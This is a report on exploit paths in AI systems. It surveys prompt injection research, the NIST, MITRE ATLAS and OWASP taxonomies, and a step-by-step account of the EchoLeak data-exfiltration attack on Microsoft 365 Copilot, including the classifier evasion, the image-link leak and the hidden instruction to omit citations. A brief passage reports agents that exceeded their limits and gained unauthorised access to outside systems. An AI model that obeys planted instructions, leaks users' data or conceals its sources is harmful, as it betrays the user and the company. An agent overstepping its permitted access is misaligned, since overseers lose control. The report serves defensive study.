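# Exploit paths in AI systems: published attacks and what attackers have used

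## What an AI system exposes to attackers

Attacks on AI systems are attempts by outsiders to steal from such a system, tamper with it, disable it or use it without permission. The target usually includes more than the model. A language model on its own only turns text into more text, so companies connect it to mailboxes, document stores, other programs and servers, and each connection is a possible way in. Researchers have published many of these attacks, but far fewer cases of criminals or spies using them are publicly documented. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) contrasts an extensive academic literature with "relatively few documented operational incidents".

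A *deployment surface* is a part of a running AI system that an outsider's input can reach. An *exploit path* is the sequence of steps an attacker follows from a deployment surface to a harmful result.

### From the prompt to the training data

A purchasing manager might ask her company's AI assistant which of her new emails need an answer today.

The software around the model first assembles a prompt from the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), followed by the manager's question. *Prompts* are the first deployment surface. Only employees can type into the prompt of an internal tool, but anyone can if the company puts the same assistant on its public website.

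Next, the software fetches the new emails, and perhaps a web page or a supplier's contract from the document store, and pastes their text into the prompt. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. *Retrieved content* is probably the easiest surface for a stranger to reach, because anyone can send an email.

The manager then asks for a reply to the supplier. The model cannot send an email itself, so it writes a request that names a function and its inputs. The surrounding software runs that function and puts the result into the next prompt. Such functions are called *tools*, and a model that works with them over several steps is an *agent*. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines agents by this loop. Outside text can enter each time the loop repeats, and what the model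 writes can become an action.

To send the email, the tool needs a credential such as a password, key or token, which often gives access to everything the manager herself can open. Credentials affect how much damage an attack can do, though they are not an attack surface because no outsider's input arrives there. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C equates the impact of a hijacked system with the worst an attacker could do with direct access to its tools.

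Much of the code in an AI system comes from elsewhere, including the library that strings the model calls together, the connector for the mail system, and add-ons that supply extra tools. A *build pipeline*, the automated process that fetches, assembles and tests the parts of a program, downloads these packages from public registries. In a supply-chain attack, someone slips malicious code into one package and can then reach every company that installs it.

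The model runs on *servers*, the company's own or a provider's, alongside control panels and gateways meant for administrators. If any of these accepts requests from the open internet, an attacker can target the system without going through the assistant.

*Training data* is also exposed. Developers train large models on text they scrape from the web, sometimes working from published lists of addresses. Vassilev and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace the pages. Training can also continue after the assistant is in use. *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), assumes a general architecture in which data from daily operation feeds back into further training. In a company that works this way, an email the assistant reads may be used to train a later model.

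### Why a model can take data for instructions

A database can keep commands and data apart. When a customer types into a web shop's search box, a properly written program passes the text to the database as a value, and the database never runs it as a command. If the program doesn't do this, an attacker can type commands into the box and the database will run them. This flaw is called SQL injection, and parameterised queries remove its cause.

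Language models have no counterpart to that repair. A model receives a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next one. In David C's example of a recruiter's tool, the developer instructs the model to score a CV that contains hidden text telling it to approve the candidate. Both instructions reach the model as the same kind of input. *Prompt injection* is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's or user's. It is called *indirect prompt injection* when the attacker plants the text in content that the system reads on its own, such as a CV, an email or a web page. The attacker then needs no account and no contact with the system, and the victim is often its legitimate user.

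Developers label each stretch of text with its source and train models to give some sources more authority than others. But *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models judge who is speaking largely by how a passage sounds. A model can therefore give a web page the user's authority if the page sounds like the user, despite its label.

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea of indirect injection, with a range of examples, some much closer to real products than others. The most alarming results came from a mock assistant with prepared emails, an address book and a simple memory. One malicious email got the assistant to send the same text to the user's contacts, like a computer worm. In another test, the assistant saved the injection to its memory, and the injection took effect again after a reset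 when the user asked about the last conversation.

Bing Chat, by contrast, was a live Microsoft product, and its browser sidebar could read whatever page the user had open. Instructions hidden in invisible text on the page made the chatbot persuade the user to give their name, then offer a link with that name encoded in it. Greshake and colleagues tested this on a local page and played the user themselves, so nobody was harmed. Their injections against GitHub Copilot, which completes programmers' code, worked in small examples but were much less effective in larger applications.

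Those models date from early 2023. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that provides better numbers. The security company Gray Swan ran it with several AI developers and government institutes. In one of its 41 scenarios, a user asks an assistant for a summary of urgent emails, and a fake marketing email gets the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the assistant took the harmful action and gave the user no hint of it in its final answer.

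The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and they succeeded at least some of the time against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. In total, 8,648 attempts succeeded, which is about 3% of all attempts, or 13% of those that participants chose to submit for judging.

These rates come from participants who saw the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which tool call they had to trigger, things a real attacker would have to find out. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, not an estimate of how often real attacks happen. Most of the models also ran with their step-by-step reasoning switched off, and they are no longer current. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of the competition through August 2026.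 However, anyone who can send one email can send hundreds, and at a rate of 0.5%, two hundred independent tries of the same quality would bring one success on average.

The models resisted most injections, but none resisted all of them. David C thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as completely as SQL injection. His judgement is based on how current models work, and he doesn't prove that a different design could not do better. His advice does not depend on that judgement. He wants developers to treat a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a privileged component that someone with fewer privileges can trick into acting for them. He finds it attractive to require that a model reading text from some party have no more privileges than that party. Applied strictly, this rule would prevent the purchasing manager's assistant from doing much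 of what the company wanted it for, because it could not send anything on her behalf once it had read the morning's post.

### Which steps need a model

Many attacks on AI products would work just as well if the product contained no model. A useful test is whether a step in the attack would still succeed with an ordinary program in the model's place. Every surface described above can be open both to attacks that depend on the model and to attacks that don't.

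| Deployment surface | A step that depends on the model | An ordinary flaw in the same place |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | A user talks the model out of its instructions | The chat page lets people in without a login |
| Retrieved content | Hidden text in an email steers the assistant | An attachment exploits a bug in the program that opens it |
| Tools | The model calls a tool because a stranger's text asked for it | The tool passes its input to a database unchecked |
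| Build pipeline | A downloaded model carries a trained-in trigger | A package runs malicious code on installation |
| Servers | Someone sends enough queries to copy the model's behaviour | A control panel has no password |
| Training data | Planted examples change how the model answers | A thief copies the dataset from an open store |

A single exploit path can cross from one column to the other. Suppose hidden text in a supplier's email gets the assistant to write a confidential price into the web address of an image. That step needs a model. The price then leaves the company because the chat window loads images from any address without confirmation. A web developer chose that behavior and can reverse it, which would close the route even if prompt injection remains unsolved. Vassilev and colleagues list image rendering among the features that attackers may be able to use this way.

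Guides to AI security differ in how much of the right-hand column they cover. Kiribuchi and colleagues omit most of it because they assume that general protections, such as those against unauthorised network access, are already in place. This is reasonable in a guide to what is new about AI, but a company that reads only such guides may overlook a control panel that has no password. Vassilev and colleagues also concentrate on AI-specific attacks, but they note that AI is software and so has the weaknesses of the ordinary software supply chain.

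There is some evidence that attackers favour ordinary methods. Pustozerova and colleagues cite studies in which attackers overwhelmingly preferred phishing, stolen credentials and supply-chain compromise to sophisticated attacks tuned against a particular model. Those studies date from 2023 and 2024, before agents were common in companies. They are also weak evidence about prompt injection, which takes little skill or money, as Greshake and colleagues noted early on. An email with hidden instructions costs about as much to send as a phishing email.

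### What counts as evidence of an attack

Suppose a researcher discovers that hidden text in an email makes a purchasing manager's AI assistant forward contracts to a stranger. She sends the email to a test account she has set up and records what happens. This *proof of concept* shows that the exploit path works in her set-up, but doesn't show whether it works under another company's settings or whether anyone else has thought of it.

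She tells the vendor, and the flaw gets a number in the *CVE* (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) catalogue, the public list of software vulnerabilities, so that everyone can track and repair it under the same name. The number is evidence that a particular product has a weakness, but a flaw can get one without anyone having exploited it.

An *incident report* describes an event. The OECD defines an AI incident as one that involves an AI system and in which harm occurred, whether or not there was an attacker. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI Incident Database, a large public collection whose cases include a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian and a wrongful arrest to which facial recognition contributed. The collection also includes near-harms. A March 2026 count found 5,499 reports on 1,366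 incidents, so counting reports as incidents gives a total about four times too high.

Incident collections cover misuse as well as attacks on AI systems. Criminals misuse AI to write phishing emails, produce deepfakes and automate malware. The AI system may then be working exactly as designed, and the victim is somebody else, whereas in an attack on an AI system, the system itself is the target. A criminal may do both, for example by having a chatbot draft the email that hijacks an assistant. Pustozerova and colleagues place incidents that the AI itself caused in a separate group, which includes recent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in which agents went beyond their intended limits and gained unauthorised access to outside systems. They use "security" to mean protecting the AI system from malicious outsiders.

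*Observed exploitation*, the narrowest of the four categories, means that someone other than a researcher or authorised tester used the attack against a real target, and that there is public evidence of it, such as a victim's logs or an investigator's findings. Only this category shows that an attacker found the path worth using. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques, makes a similar distinction with its labels *feasible*, *demonstrated* and *realized*.

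People probably confuse the four stages mainly because one flaw can pass through all of them under a single name. Loose wording adds to the confusion, even among specialists. Dziemian and colleagues write that indirect prompt injection has been "vastly validated in production", but they cite tests of live products by security researchers. Pustozerova and colleagues plot AI incidents that have an officially assigned vulnerability, and in their text describe the same group as intentional exploitation of known vulnerabilities. A CVE number attached to an incident identifies the flaw but doesn't show that an attacker used it.

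A lack of observed exploitation is also hard to interpret. Victims may not report an attack, or may never notice it, because the competition's winning attacks mostly left the user with a normal-looking answer. Pustozerova and colleagues add that the EU's AI Act requires companies to keep certain logs for at least six months, and that a company that keeps them only that long may have deleted the evidence before anyone recognises a slow compromise. A lack of reports is therefore fairly good evidence that nobody is exploiting a flaw that crashes servers, but much weaker evidence when the flaw lets attackers copy a mailbox without the user noticing.

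## How NIST, MITRE and OWASP classify attacks

Two companies can suffer the same kind of attack, but one may report a data leak and the other a prompt injection. Published classifications help security teams recognise that both reports describe the same kind of attack. Three of the best known come from NIST, MITRE and OWASP. MITRE is an American non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation known mainly for its list of flaws in web applications.

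The three organisations classify different things. NIST's taxonomy covers whole attacks and helps readers work out what an attacker wants and what access they need. MITRE's ATLAS catalogue divides attacks into steps, so an investigator can record what happened and in what order. OWASP writes for people who build applications and want to know what could go wrong with them.

### NIST: goals and access

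Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by five features: the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

Predictive AI sorts or scores its input, as a fraud detector does, while generative AI produces new text, images or code. Most current worry is about generative systems, but Vassilev and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that predictive systems still dominated industrial use.

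An attack takes place during either training or deployment. Planting false examples in a dataset is a training-stage attack called *poisoning*. Altering a stop sign so that a car's finished model takes it for a speed limit sign is a deployment-stage attack called *evasion*.

The taxonomy defines an attacker's goals by the property of the system they violate. An attack on *availability* stops legitimate users from getting useful service. An attack on *integrity* makes the system produce wrong results, or results that the attacker chose. An attack on *privacy* extracts information about the training data, the model or anything the system can read. For generative AI, the taxonomy adds *misuse*, in which an attacker gets around the owner's limits on the system, for example by getting a chatbot to give instructions it should refuse to give.

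Capabilities are what an attacker can control or reach. He might control some of the training data or the model itself, or only be able to send queries. With generative AI, he may also control a resource that the system reads while running, such as a web page. Knowledge ranges from *white-box*, where the attacker knows the model's internal parameters, to *black-box*, where he sees only its answers. The chapter on generative AI has no separate section on knowledge, perhaps because attackers can often inject prompts without knowing anything about the model's internals.

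NIST's index gives each class of attack an identifier, such as NISTAML.015 for indirect prompt injection. The generative AI half of the index has 20 entries but only 13 different classes, because several classes appear under more than one attacker goal. Indirect prompt injection appears under availability, integrity and privacy. For example, hidden text on a web page could stop an assistant from answering, make it answer wrongly or make it leak a file. Classifying an attack in NIST's terms therefore requires identifying both its class and what the attacker used it for.

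The index isn't entirely consistent. It puts "Supply chain attacks" at the same level as availability, integrity and privacy, although those three are properties an attacker violates and a supply chain is a means of access. The only class under the supply chain heading is model poisoning, but the chapter on supply-chain attacks also covers data poisoning.

Vassilev and colleagues leave out failures that involve no attacker, such as ordinary inaccuracy. They describe defences and their limits but do not recommend how much risk an organisation should accept, because they think this depends too much on the organisation and the application.

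### MITRE ATLAS: the steps of an attack

ATLAS stands for Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of what attackers do in ordinary computer networks, and intends people to use the two together.

A *tactic* is the attacker's aim at one step of an attack, and a *technique* is a way to achieve it. For example, an attacker whose tactic is Exfiltration, or getting data out of a company, might use the technique of making an AI agent send the data through one of its own tools. Many techniques have more specific variants, called *sub-techniques*. ATLAS also contains *mitigations*, which are defences against particular techniques, and *case studies*, which describe whole attacks as sequences of techniques. Analysts can use the same names to describe a new attack and look for techniques that many attackers depend on, as in the Center for Threat-Informed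 Defense's *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation* (2026).

MITRE (2026) lists 16 tactics in its July 2026 data, and 14 of them link to a counterpart in ATT&CK. These include Reconnaissance (gathering information about the target), Persistence (keeping access after a restart or a password change) and Impact (disrupting or damaging the system).

Two tactics in MITRE ATLAS, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, have no counterpart in ATT&CK. AI Model Access covers the ways an attacker can reach a model, which can be as simple as using a product that contains it. AI Attack Staging covers preparations such as training a stand-in for the target model and testing malicious inputs on the stand-in. MITRE notes that attackers can do some of this work offline, where defenders have little chance of stopping them.

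#### How the catalogue has grown

MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies in the September 2025 release. According to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide from a security company, the November release had 16 tactics, 84 techniques, 56 sub-techniques, 32 mitigations and 42 case studies. The added tactic was Lateral Movement, which means moving from one compromised system to others nearby. MITRE (2026) lists 101 techniques under the same 16 tactics in its May 2026 data. That count almost certainly excludes sub-techniques, because the November release already had 140 techniques and sub-techniques combined.

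The number of techniques therefore grew by about half in eight months. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a project with companies including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase helped to develop more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies. MITRE also moved to monthly releases. With more people writing entries, the catalogue would have grown even if attackers had done nothing new, so its growth doesn't mean that attacks on AI also grew by half.

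According to MITRE's fact sheet, ATLAS draws on both real attacks and realistic demonstrations by security teams. A case study may therefore describe an exercise with no victims, although Vectra AI says that the case studies document real-world attacks.

Much of the new material concerns agents. In September 2025 MITRE added 15 techniques and sub-techniques, most of which it developed with the security company Zenity. They include planting instructions in an agent's memory, stealing credentials from its settings and finding out which events trigger it. MITRE also renamed "LLM Plugin Compromise" as "AI Agent Tool Invocation", so a technique that looks new in a later release may be an existing one with a new name.

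The July 2026 data contain several later additions, including these five sub-techniques:

| Added in 2026 | Sub-technique | What the attacker does | MITRE's evidence level |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Poisoned AI Agent Tool | Relies on a victim's agent to call a malicious tool | Realized |
| March | AI Agent Tool | Compromises a tool in order to get into the systems of those who use it | Realized |
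| March | Agentic Resource Consumption | Steers an agent into expensive or endless work | Feasible |
| April | AI Agent Configuration | Collects exposed settings files that may reveal an agent's tools and credentials | Demonstrated |
| July | Modify Prompt Construction Logic | Changes the template that comes with a model, so that later prompts carry hidden instructions | Demonstrated |

The first two rows can describe two steps of the same attack. An attacker compromises a tool, and later the victim's agent calls it. A defender might catch the first step by checking tools before installation and the second by watching what the agent does. In the July addition, the attacker leaves the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) unchanged, so a company that checks only the weights would find nothing wrong.

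#### What the evidence levels mean

Since September 2025, MITRE has published an evidence level, called "technique maturity", for each technique. *Feasible* means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. *Demonstrated* means it has worked in an authorised test, or in a demonstration on a realistic AI system. *Realized* means a real attacker has used it in an incident that targeted such a system. Users of the ATLAS website can filter techniques by level.

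In the July 2026 data, the lowest-numbered part of the catalogue (AML.T0000 to AML.T0044) breaks down as follows:

| Evidence level | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Realized | 20 | 15 |
| Demonstrated | 11 | 19 |
| Feasible | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 33 | 44 |

These proportions probably don't hold for the whole catalogue. MITRE created all 33 of these techniques between 2021 and 2023, so attackers have had several years to use them and investigators to notice. The count leaves out the main entries for prompt injection and for most agent techniques, which have higher technique numbers.

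Some of the 20 realized techniques are not attacks on a model. Six of them, including using stolen accounts and copying files from a local system, have only the platform label "Enterprise" and none of the three labels for kinds of AI. These steps would work in a company that had no AI. Some realized techniques involve using AI against other targets, such as obtaining a generative model to help write phishing messages.

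Sub-techniques generally have lower levels than techniques. In this part of the catalogue, no technique has a lower level than any of its sub-techniques, so a single sub-technique that attackers have used may be enough to make the whole technique realized. For example, MITRE rates "Exfiltration via AI Inference API", which means getting private information out of a model by querying it, as realized. It gives the same level to one sub-technique, copying the model. It rates the other two, working out whether a particular record was in the training data and reconstructing training data from the model's answers, as only feasible. The technique's rating is therefore not evidence that attackers are already reconstructing people's records this way.

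The levels don't measure difficulty either. MITRE rates searching journals and conference proceedings as only "feasible", although it is easy to do. Presumably nobody has documented an attacker doing this before an attack, and an investigator would rarely be able to find out whether one had.

#### AI in ATT&CK

ATT&CK also includes attacks on AI systems. Version 19, from April 2026, includes a warning that attackers may use invisible text characters to hide prompt injections in emails or documents. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense reproduces the passage.

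MITRE released version 20 of ATT&CK on 13 October 2026. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) reports new "AI-focused and AI-enabled" techniques in the Enterprise section, which covers company networks and now has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques. "AI-focused" presumably refers to techniques aimed at AI systems and "AI-enabled" to attackers' use of AI, but the summary doesn't define either term or give the number of these techniques. The release also includes a breach of Mexican government infrastructure in which AI helped the attackers. A search of ATT&CK for "AI" will therefore return both attacks on AI systems and attacks that use AI.

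According to the April edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026), ATT&CK's Enterprise section split its Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment. ATLAS still had a single Defense Evasion tactic in July, so an analyst who uses both catalogues has to decide which of the two ATT&CK tactics applies.

### OWASP: what builders should look for

OWASP has one list for applications that use large language models (LLMs) and another for agents. The 2025 edition of the LLM list has these entries:

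| Rank | Entry | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer didn't intend |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | The application reveals personal data, business secrets or credentials |
| 3 | Supply chain | A model, dataset or package from a third party has a flaw or a malicious change |
| 4 | Data and model poisoning | Someone tampers with data or a model to change how the model behaves |
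| 5 | Improper output handling | Other software trusts the model's output without checking it |
| 6 | Excessive agency | The system has more functions, permissions or independence than its job requires |
| 7 | System prompt leakage | A user extracts standing instructions that contain secrets |
| 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | The index that the system searches for relevant documents leaks data or returns planted text |
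| 9 | Misinformation | The model produces something false and people rely on it |
| 10 | Unbounded consumption | Users can send so many requests that they run up costs, block the service or copy the model |

Some of these risks need no attacker. A model can produce misinformation even when everybody is using it honestly, so that entry has no place in NIST's taxonomy. Excessive agency also exists before any attack. If an assistant only has to summarise emails but its mail connector can also delete them, the developer has already made a mistake, and an attacker or a model error may later cause a loss.

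OWASP (2025) published the agent list on 9 December 2025, after work with more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners. Its full title is the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*:

| Rank | Entry | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent goal hijack | An attacker redirects the agent's task or plan |
| 2 | Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a permitted tool in a harmful way |
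| 3 | Identity and privilege abuse | The agent gains or inherits access that it shouldn't have for the task |
| 4 | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A third party's tool, add-on or agent is malicious or has been altered |
| 5 | Unexpected code execution | The agent writes or runs code that an attacker has influenced |
| 6 | Memory and context poisoning | Planted information stays with the agent and affects later decisions |
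| 7 | Insecure inter-agent communication | Agents accept messages without properly checking who sent them or whether they have changed |
| 8 | Cascading failures | One fault spreads through connected agents and systems |
| 9 | Human-agent trust exploitation | People approve something harmful because they trust the agent |
| 10 | Rogue agents | An agent departs from its intended role and does harm while appearing legitimate |

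The agent list overlaps with the LLM list but puts more weight on what happens after the model has accepted a bad instruction. A chatbot's wrong answer may do no harm until somebody acts on it, but an agent may act on its own wrong answer immediately (entry 2), store it in memory (entry 6) and pass it to another agent (entry 7).

A single OWASP entry can cover techniques with different levels of evidence, so its rank doesn't indicate whether attackers have used them. For example, "Unbounded consumption" includes techniques at all three of MITRE's levels. MITRE rates running up a victim's bill as feasible, overloading an AI service as demonstrated, and copying a model through repeated queries as realized. A company that wants to know whether attackers use any of these techniques first has to separate the entry into its individual techniques.

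### One invoice, classified three ways

Suppose an accounts clerk has an email assistant that can read her department's inbox, search the company's files and send messages. An outsider sends the inbox an ordinary question and gets a reply that appears to be written by an AI. He opens a free email account and uses it to send an invoice. In white text on the white page, he includes an instruction to find the company's customer list and forward it to him. The next morning, the clerk asks the assistant for a summary of unpaid invoices. The assistant reads the invoice, follows the hidden instruction and sends him the list, then gives the clerk an accurate summary.

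NIST's taxonomy classifies this as indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015), an attack on a generative system during deployment. The attacker's goal is to compromise privacy, and their main capability is control over a document that the system reads. They need very little knowledge of the model. If the hidden text had also made the assistant report the invoice as approved, the attack would have violated integrity as well.

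This lets a defender rule out some measures. A stronger login wouldn't stop the outsider, because he never logs in to the assistant, and cleaning the training data wouldn't help, because he never touches it. But the label covers everything from the invoice's arrival to the loss of the file, so it doesn't show that the assistant had to make at least two tool calls in between, one to search and one to send, or that the company could have blocked either.

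In ATLAS, the same attack becomes a sequence:

| What happens | Tactic | Technique |
|---|---|---|
| The outsider tests whether an AI handles the inbox | Reconnaissance | Active Scanning |
| He opens an email account | Resource Development | Establish Accounts |
| The assistant reads the invoice and follows the hidden text | Execution | LLM Prompt Injection |
| It searches the company's files for the customer list | Collection | Data from AI Services |
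| It emails the list to the outsider | Exfiltration | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation |

The match is close. MITRE's description of Active Scanning mentions emailing a company's service addresses and checking the replies for signs of an AI agent. Zenity's account of the agent techniques lists sending emails as one way an attacker can carry out the final step.

The evidence levels are less helpful here. MITRE rates Active Scanning as realized, but that entry also covers scanning a network for open ports, which attackers have done for decades, so the rating doesn't establish that anyone has used a test email to look for an AI assistant. MITRE also rates each technique separately. Even if every technique in the table were rated realized, attackers could have used them in five unrelated incidents. Only a case study or an incident report can show whether anyone has followed the whole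 exploit path.

On OWASP's LLM list, the attack falls under prompt injection, excessive agency and sensitive information disclosure. On the agent list, it falls under agent goal hijack and tool misuse, and perhaps also identity and privilege abuse, if the assistant could open files unrelated to invoices. These entries draw attention to the builder's decisions, such as whether the assistant needed to send files to strangers or needed the customer list. The NIST label doesn't cover these questions, and an analyst using ATLAS would have to look for the answers among the mitigations. But the OWASP entries don't record the order of events or the attacker's preparations, so an investigator couldn't reconstruct the attack from them.

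### Do overlapping categories matter?

The invoice attack matches three of the ten entries on OWASP's list. The list is arguably badly made, because it mixes causes, weaknesses and harms. Prompt injection is something an attacker does, excessive agency is a weakness in the design, and disclosure of sensitive information is a harm that may follow. A list of health risks that included smoking, high blood pressure and stroke would have the same problem. A doctor could still work through it with a patient, but it would be odd to rank smoking against stroke when one helps to cause the other.

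For a builder working through the list, I-can-fix-this-part is more useful than a clean set of categories.

The three entries call for different fixes. The builder can make injection less likely to succeed, remove the assistant's ability to email strangers, and deny it access to the customer list. If OWASP merged all three under prompt injection, a builder might conclude that they can do nothing until someone solves prompt injection.

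The objection is much stronger when people use the categories to count incidents. Ten incidents like the invoice attack would produce ten cases of prompt injection, ten of excessive agency and ten of disclosure, and someone who added these up would report thirty incidents.

NIST's taxonomy and MITRE's ATLAS both have overlapping categories, so one attack can fit several. MITRE notes that techniques for gaining higher permissions often overlap with techniques for keeping access. A poisoned dataset from an outside supplier could fit at least three ATLAS entries: those for compromised data in the supply chain, poisoning training data and poisoning a model.

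MITRE's ATLAS has two entries for copying a model, depending on why the attacker wants the copy. In both, the attacker sends the model many queries, collects the answers and trains a second model on them. The entry is "Train Proxy via Replication" if the attacker wants the copy in order to prepare another attack, and "Extract AI Model" if he wants it for its own sake. MITRE describes the procedure in almost the same words both times, but rates the first as demonstrated and the second as realized. An investigator who finds only the queries in a log can't tell which entry applies.

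Analysts can avoid most of this by counting each incident once and giving it every label that fits. The shares for the labels may then add up to more than 100%, which is fine as long as nobody presents them as parts of a whole. If each incident gets only one category, the percentages add up to 100%, but two analysts could put the invoice attack in different categories and report different trends from the same incidents.

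## EchoLeak: an email that made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant in Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office products. When an employee asks it a question, it searches the emails, files and chats she can access and bases its answer on what it finds. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, found a way to steal some of that material by sending her an email. They named the flaw EchoLeak, and it later received the number CVE-2025-32711.

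The attack closely resembles the invented invoice attack, but Copilot could not send emails on its own, so the attacker needed another way to get the data out. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Ravia (2025) gives the discoverers' own account and calls EchoLeak the first *zero-click* flaw in a major AI application, meaning that the employee doesn't have to open the email or click on anything. She only has to ask Copilot a question, as she normally would.

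### How the data got out

The email first had to get past a classifier that Microsoft had trained to detect indirect prompt injections and block them from reaching the model. Aim Labs wrote the instructions as if they were for the human recipient and never mentioned AI. Business emails often contain requests to compile information, so the classifier had little evidence that this one was an attack. Ravia adds that good collections of real injections, which developers need to train such classifiers, are scarce.

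Copilot then had to retrieve the email while answering a question about something else. Retrieval systems typically look for passages close in meaning to the question, so a short email on one subject would rarely come up. Aim Labs sent a long email with sections on many subjects employees ask about, such as leave and onboarding, and repeated the instructions in each section. The researchers didn't know how Copilot's retrieval worked internally, and Ravia gives no success rate, but the email came up for questions on various topics. This step had no real safeguard. Copilot drew on both strangers' emails and internal files, and Ravia knows of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack.

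The model now had the company's confidential material in the same prompt as the stranger's instructions to pick out the most sensitive information and put it into a web address. Copilot's permission system is meant to protect confidential files, but it checked only the employee's access, which covered all of this material, and not the email sender's. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted text gets the model to use trusted data without the user's consent. He wants a narrower term than prompt injection because engineers can defend against a specific behaviour more easily than against a whole family of attacks.

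A web address in an answer does no harm until something opens it. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but Microsoft's filter missed one way of writing links in Markdown, the notation that chatbots use to format text, though it caught the usual one. The employee would still have had to click on the link, so Aim Labs had Copilot write the address as an image, which browsers load automatically.

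The last barrier was the *content security policy* of Copilot's web page, a list of the sites from which the browser may load images. The attacker's server wasn't on the list, but Microsoft's own services were, and some of them fetch outside pages on request. The researchers first found one in SharePoint, but it worked only if the employee accepted an invitation to an unfamiliar site. They then found one in Teams that didn't require this. The browser sent its request to Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams fetched the attacker's address, which contained the stolen data.

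Copilot normally names the sources of an answer, which might have alerted the employee to the email. In the email, the researchers asked Copilot not to mention it "for compliance reasons", and Copilot did not cite it. Reddy and Gujral (2025), whose case study *EchoLeak* is based on public information, think the employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

The incomplete link filter and the overly broad list of allowed sites are ordinary web security flaws. A complete filter would have stopped the leak even if the attacker fully controlled the model. A stricter list of allowed sites would have stopped the automatic leak, but the employee could still have leaked data by clicking a link.

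### What Microsoft said

Microsoft gave EchoLeak a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high). According to the record reproduced in GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, both scores assume an easy attack over the network that needs no account and no action by the victim. The scores differ because Microsoft also counted effects beyond the flawed component and a small effect on data integrity. Neither score depends on whether anyone has used the flaw.

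Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft had begun partial repairs by April, completed the fix in May and published its advisory on 11 June, the same day Aim Labs published its research. The attack remained possible for about four months after Microsoft learned of it, and for an unknown period before that.

Published accounts differ slightly on whether the flaw had victims. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft's disclosure said that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild and that users didn't need to do anything. Ravia writes that Microsoft "has confirmed that no customers were affected", but says only that Aim Labs is not aware of any affected customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) says Microsoft reported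 no *known* exploitation against customers.

A company can truthfully report no known exploitation without having looked hard, but to establish that no customer was affected, Microsoft would have had to search months of records for signs of the attack. It may have done so, since it ran both Copilot and the Teams service that passed the data on, but Ravia doesn't say how Microsoft checked.

The record also contains an assessment by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, which reads "Exploitation: none". CISA recorded it on 14 June 2025, three days after the disclosure, and the November 2026 copy still has that date. The assessment presumably summarizes what was publicly known that week, so it adds little to Microsoft's own statement.

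Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind and write that someone had "weaponized" prompt injection. EchoLeak targeted a real product, but only researchers are known to have used it, so the path counts as "demonstrated" in MITRE's terms.

### Why outsiders can't check

Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so Microsoft could repair it for everyone at once with a *server-side fix*, which customers don't have to install. With ordinary software, some customers take months to install an update, and attackers use the published flaw against them in the meantime.

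Those late attacks are also one of the main ways the public learns that criminals want to use a flaw. No such attacks could follow EchoLeak's publication, because Microsoft had already fixed the flaw. Anyone who exploited it must have found it independently before the fix. The lack of known victims is therefore very weak evidence about whether criminals would have used EchoLeak if they had known about it.

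Outsiders can't investigate the earlier period very well either. Researchers can install an old version of ordinary software to study a flaw, but nobody outside Microsoft has the old Copilot. Reddy and Gujral did not reproduce the attack, and they warn that some of their conclusions are inferences because Microsoft's filters are proprietary. Customers could search old mailboxes for suspicious emails, but the attack was designed to look like normal business correspondence. Even if they found such an email, they would need to know whether Copilot had retrieved it and what the answer contained. The request from Teams to the attacker's server would have been in Microsoft's records, not theirs.

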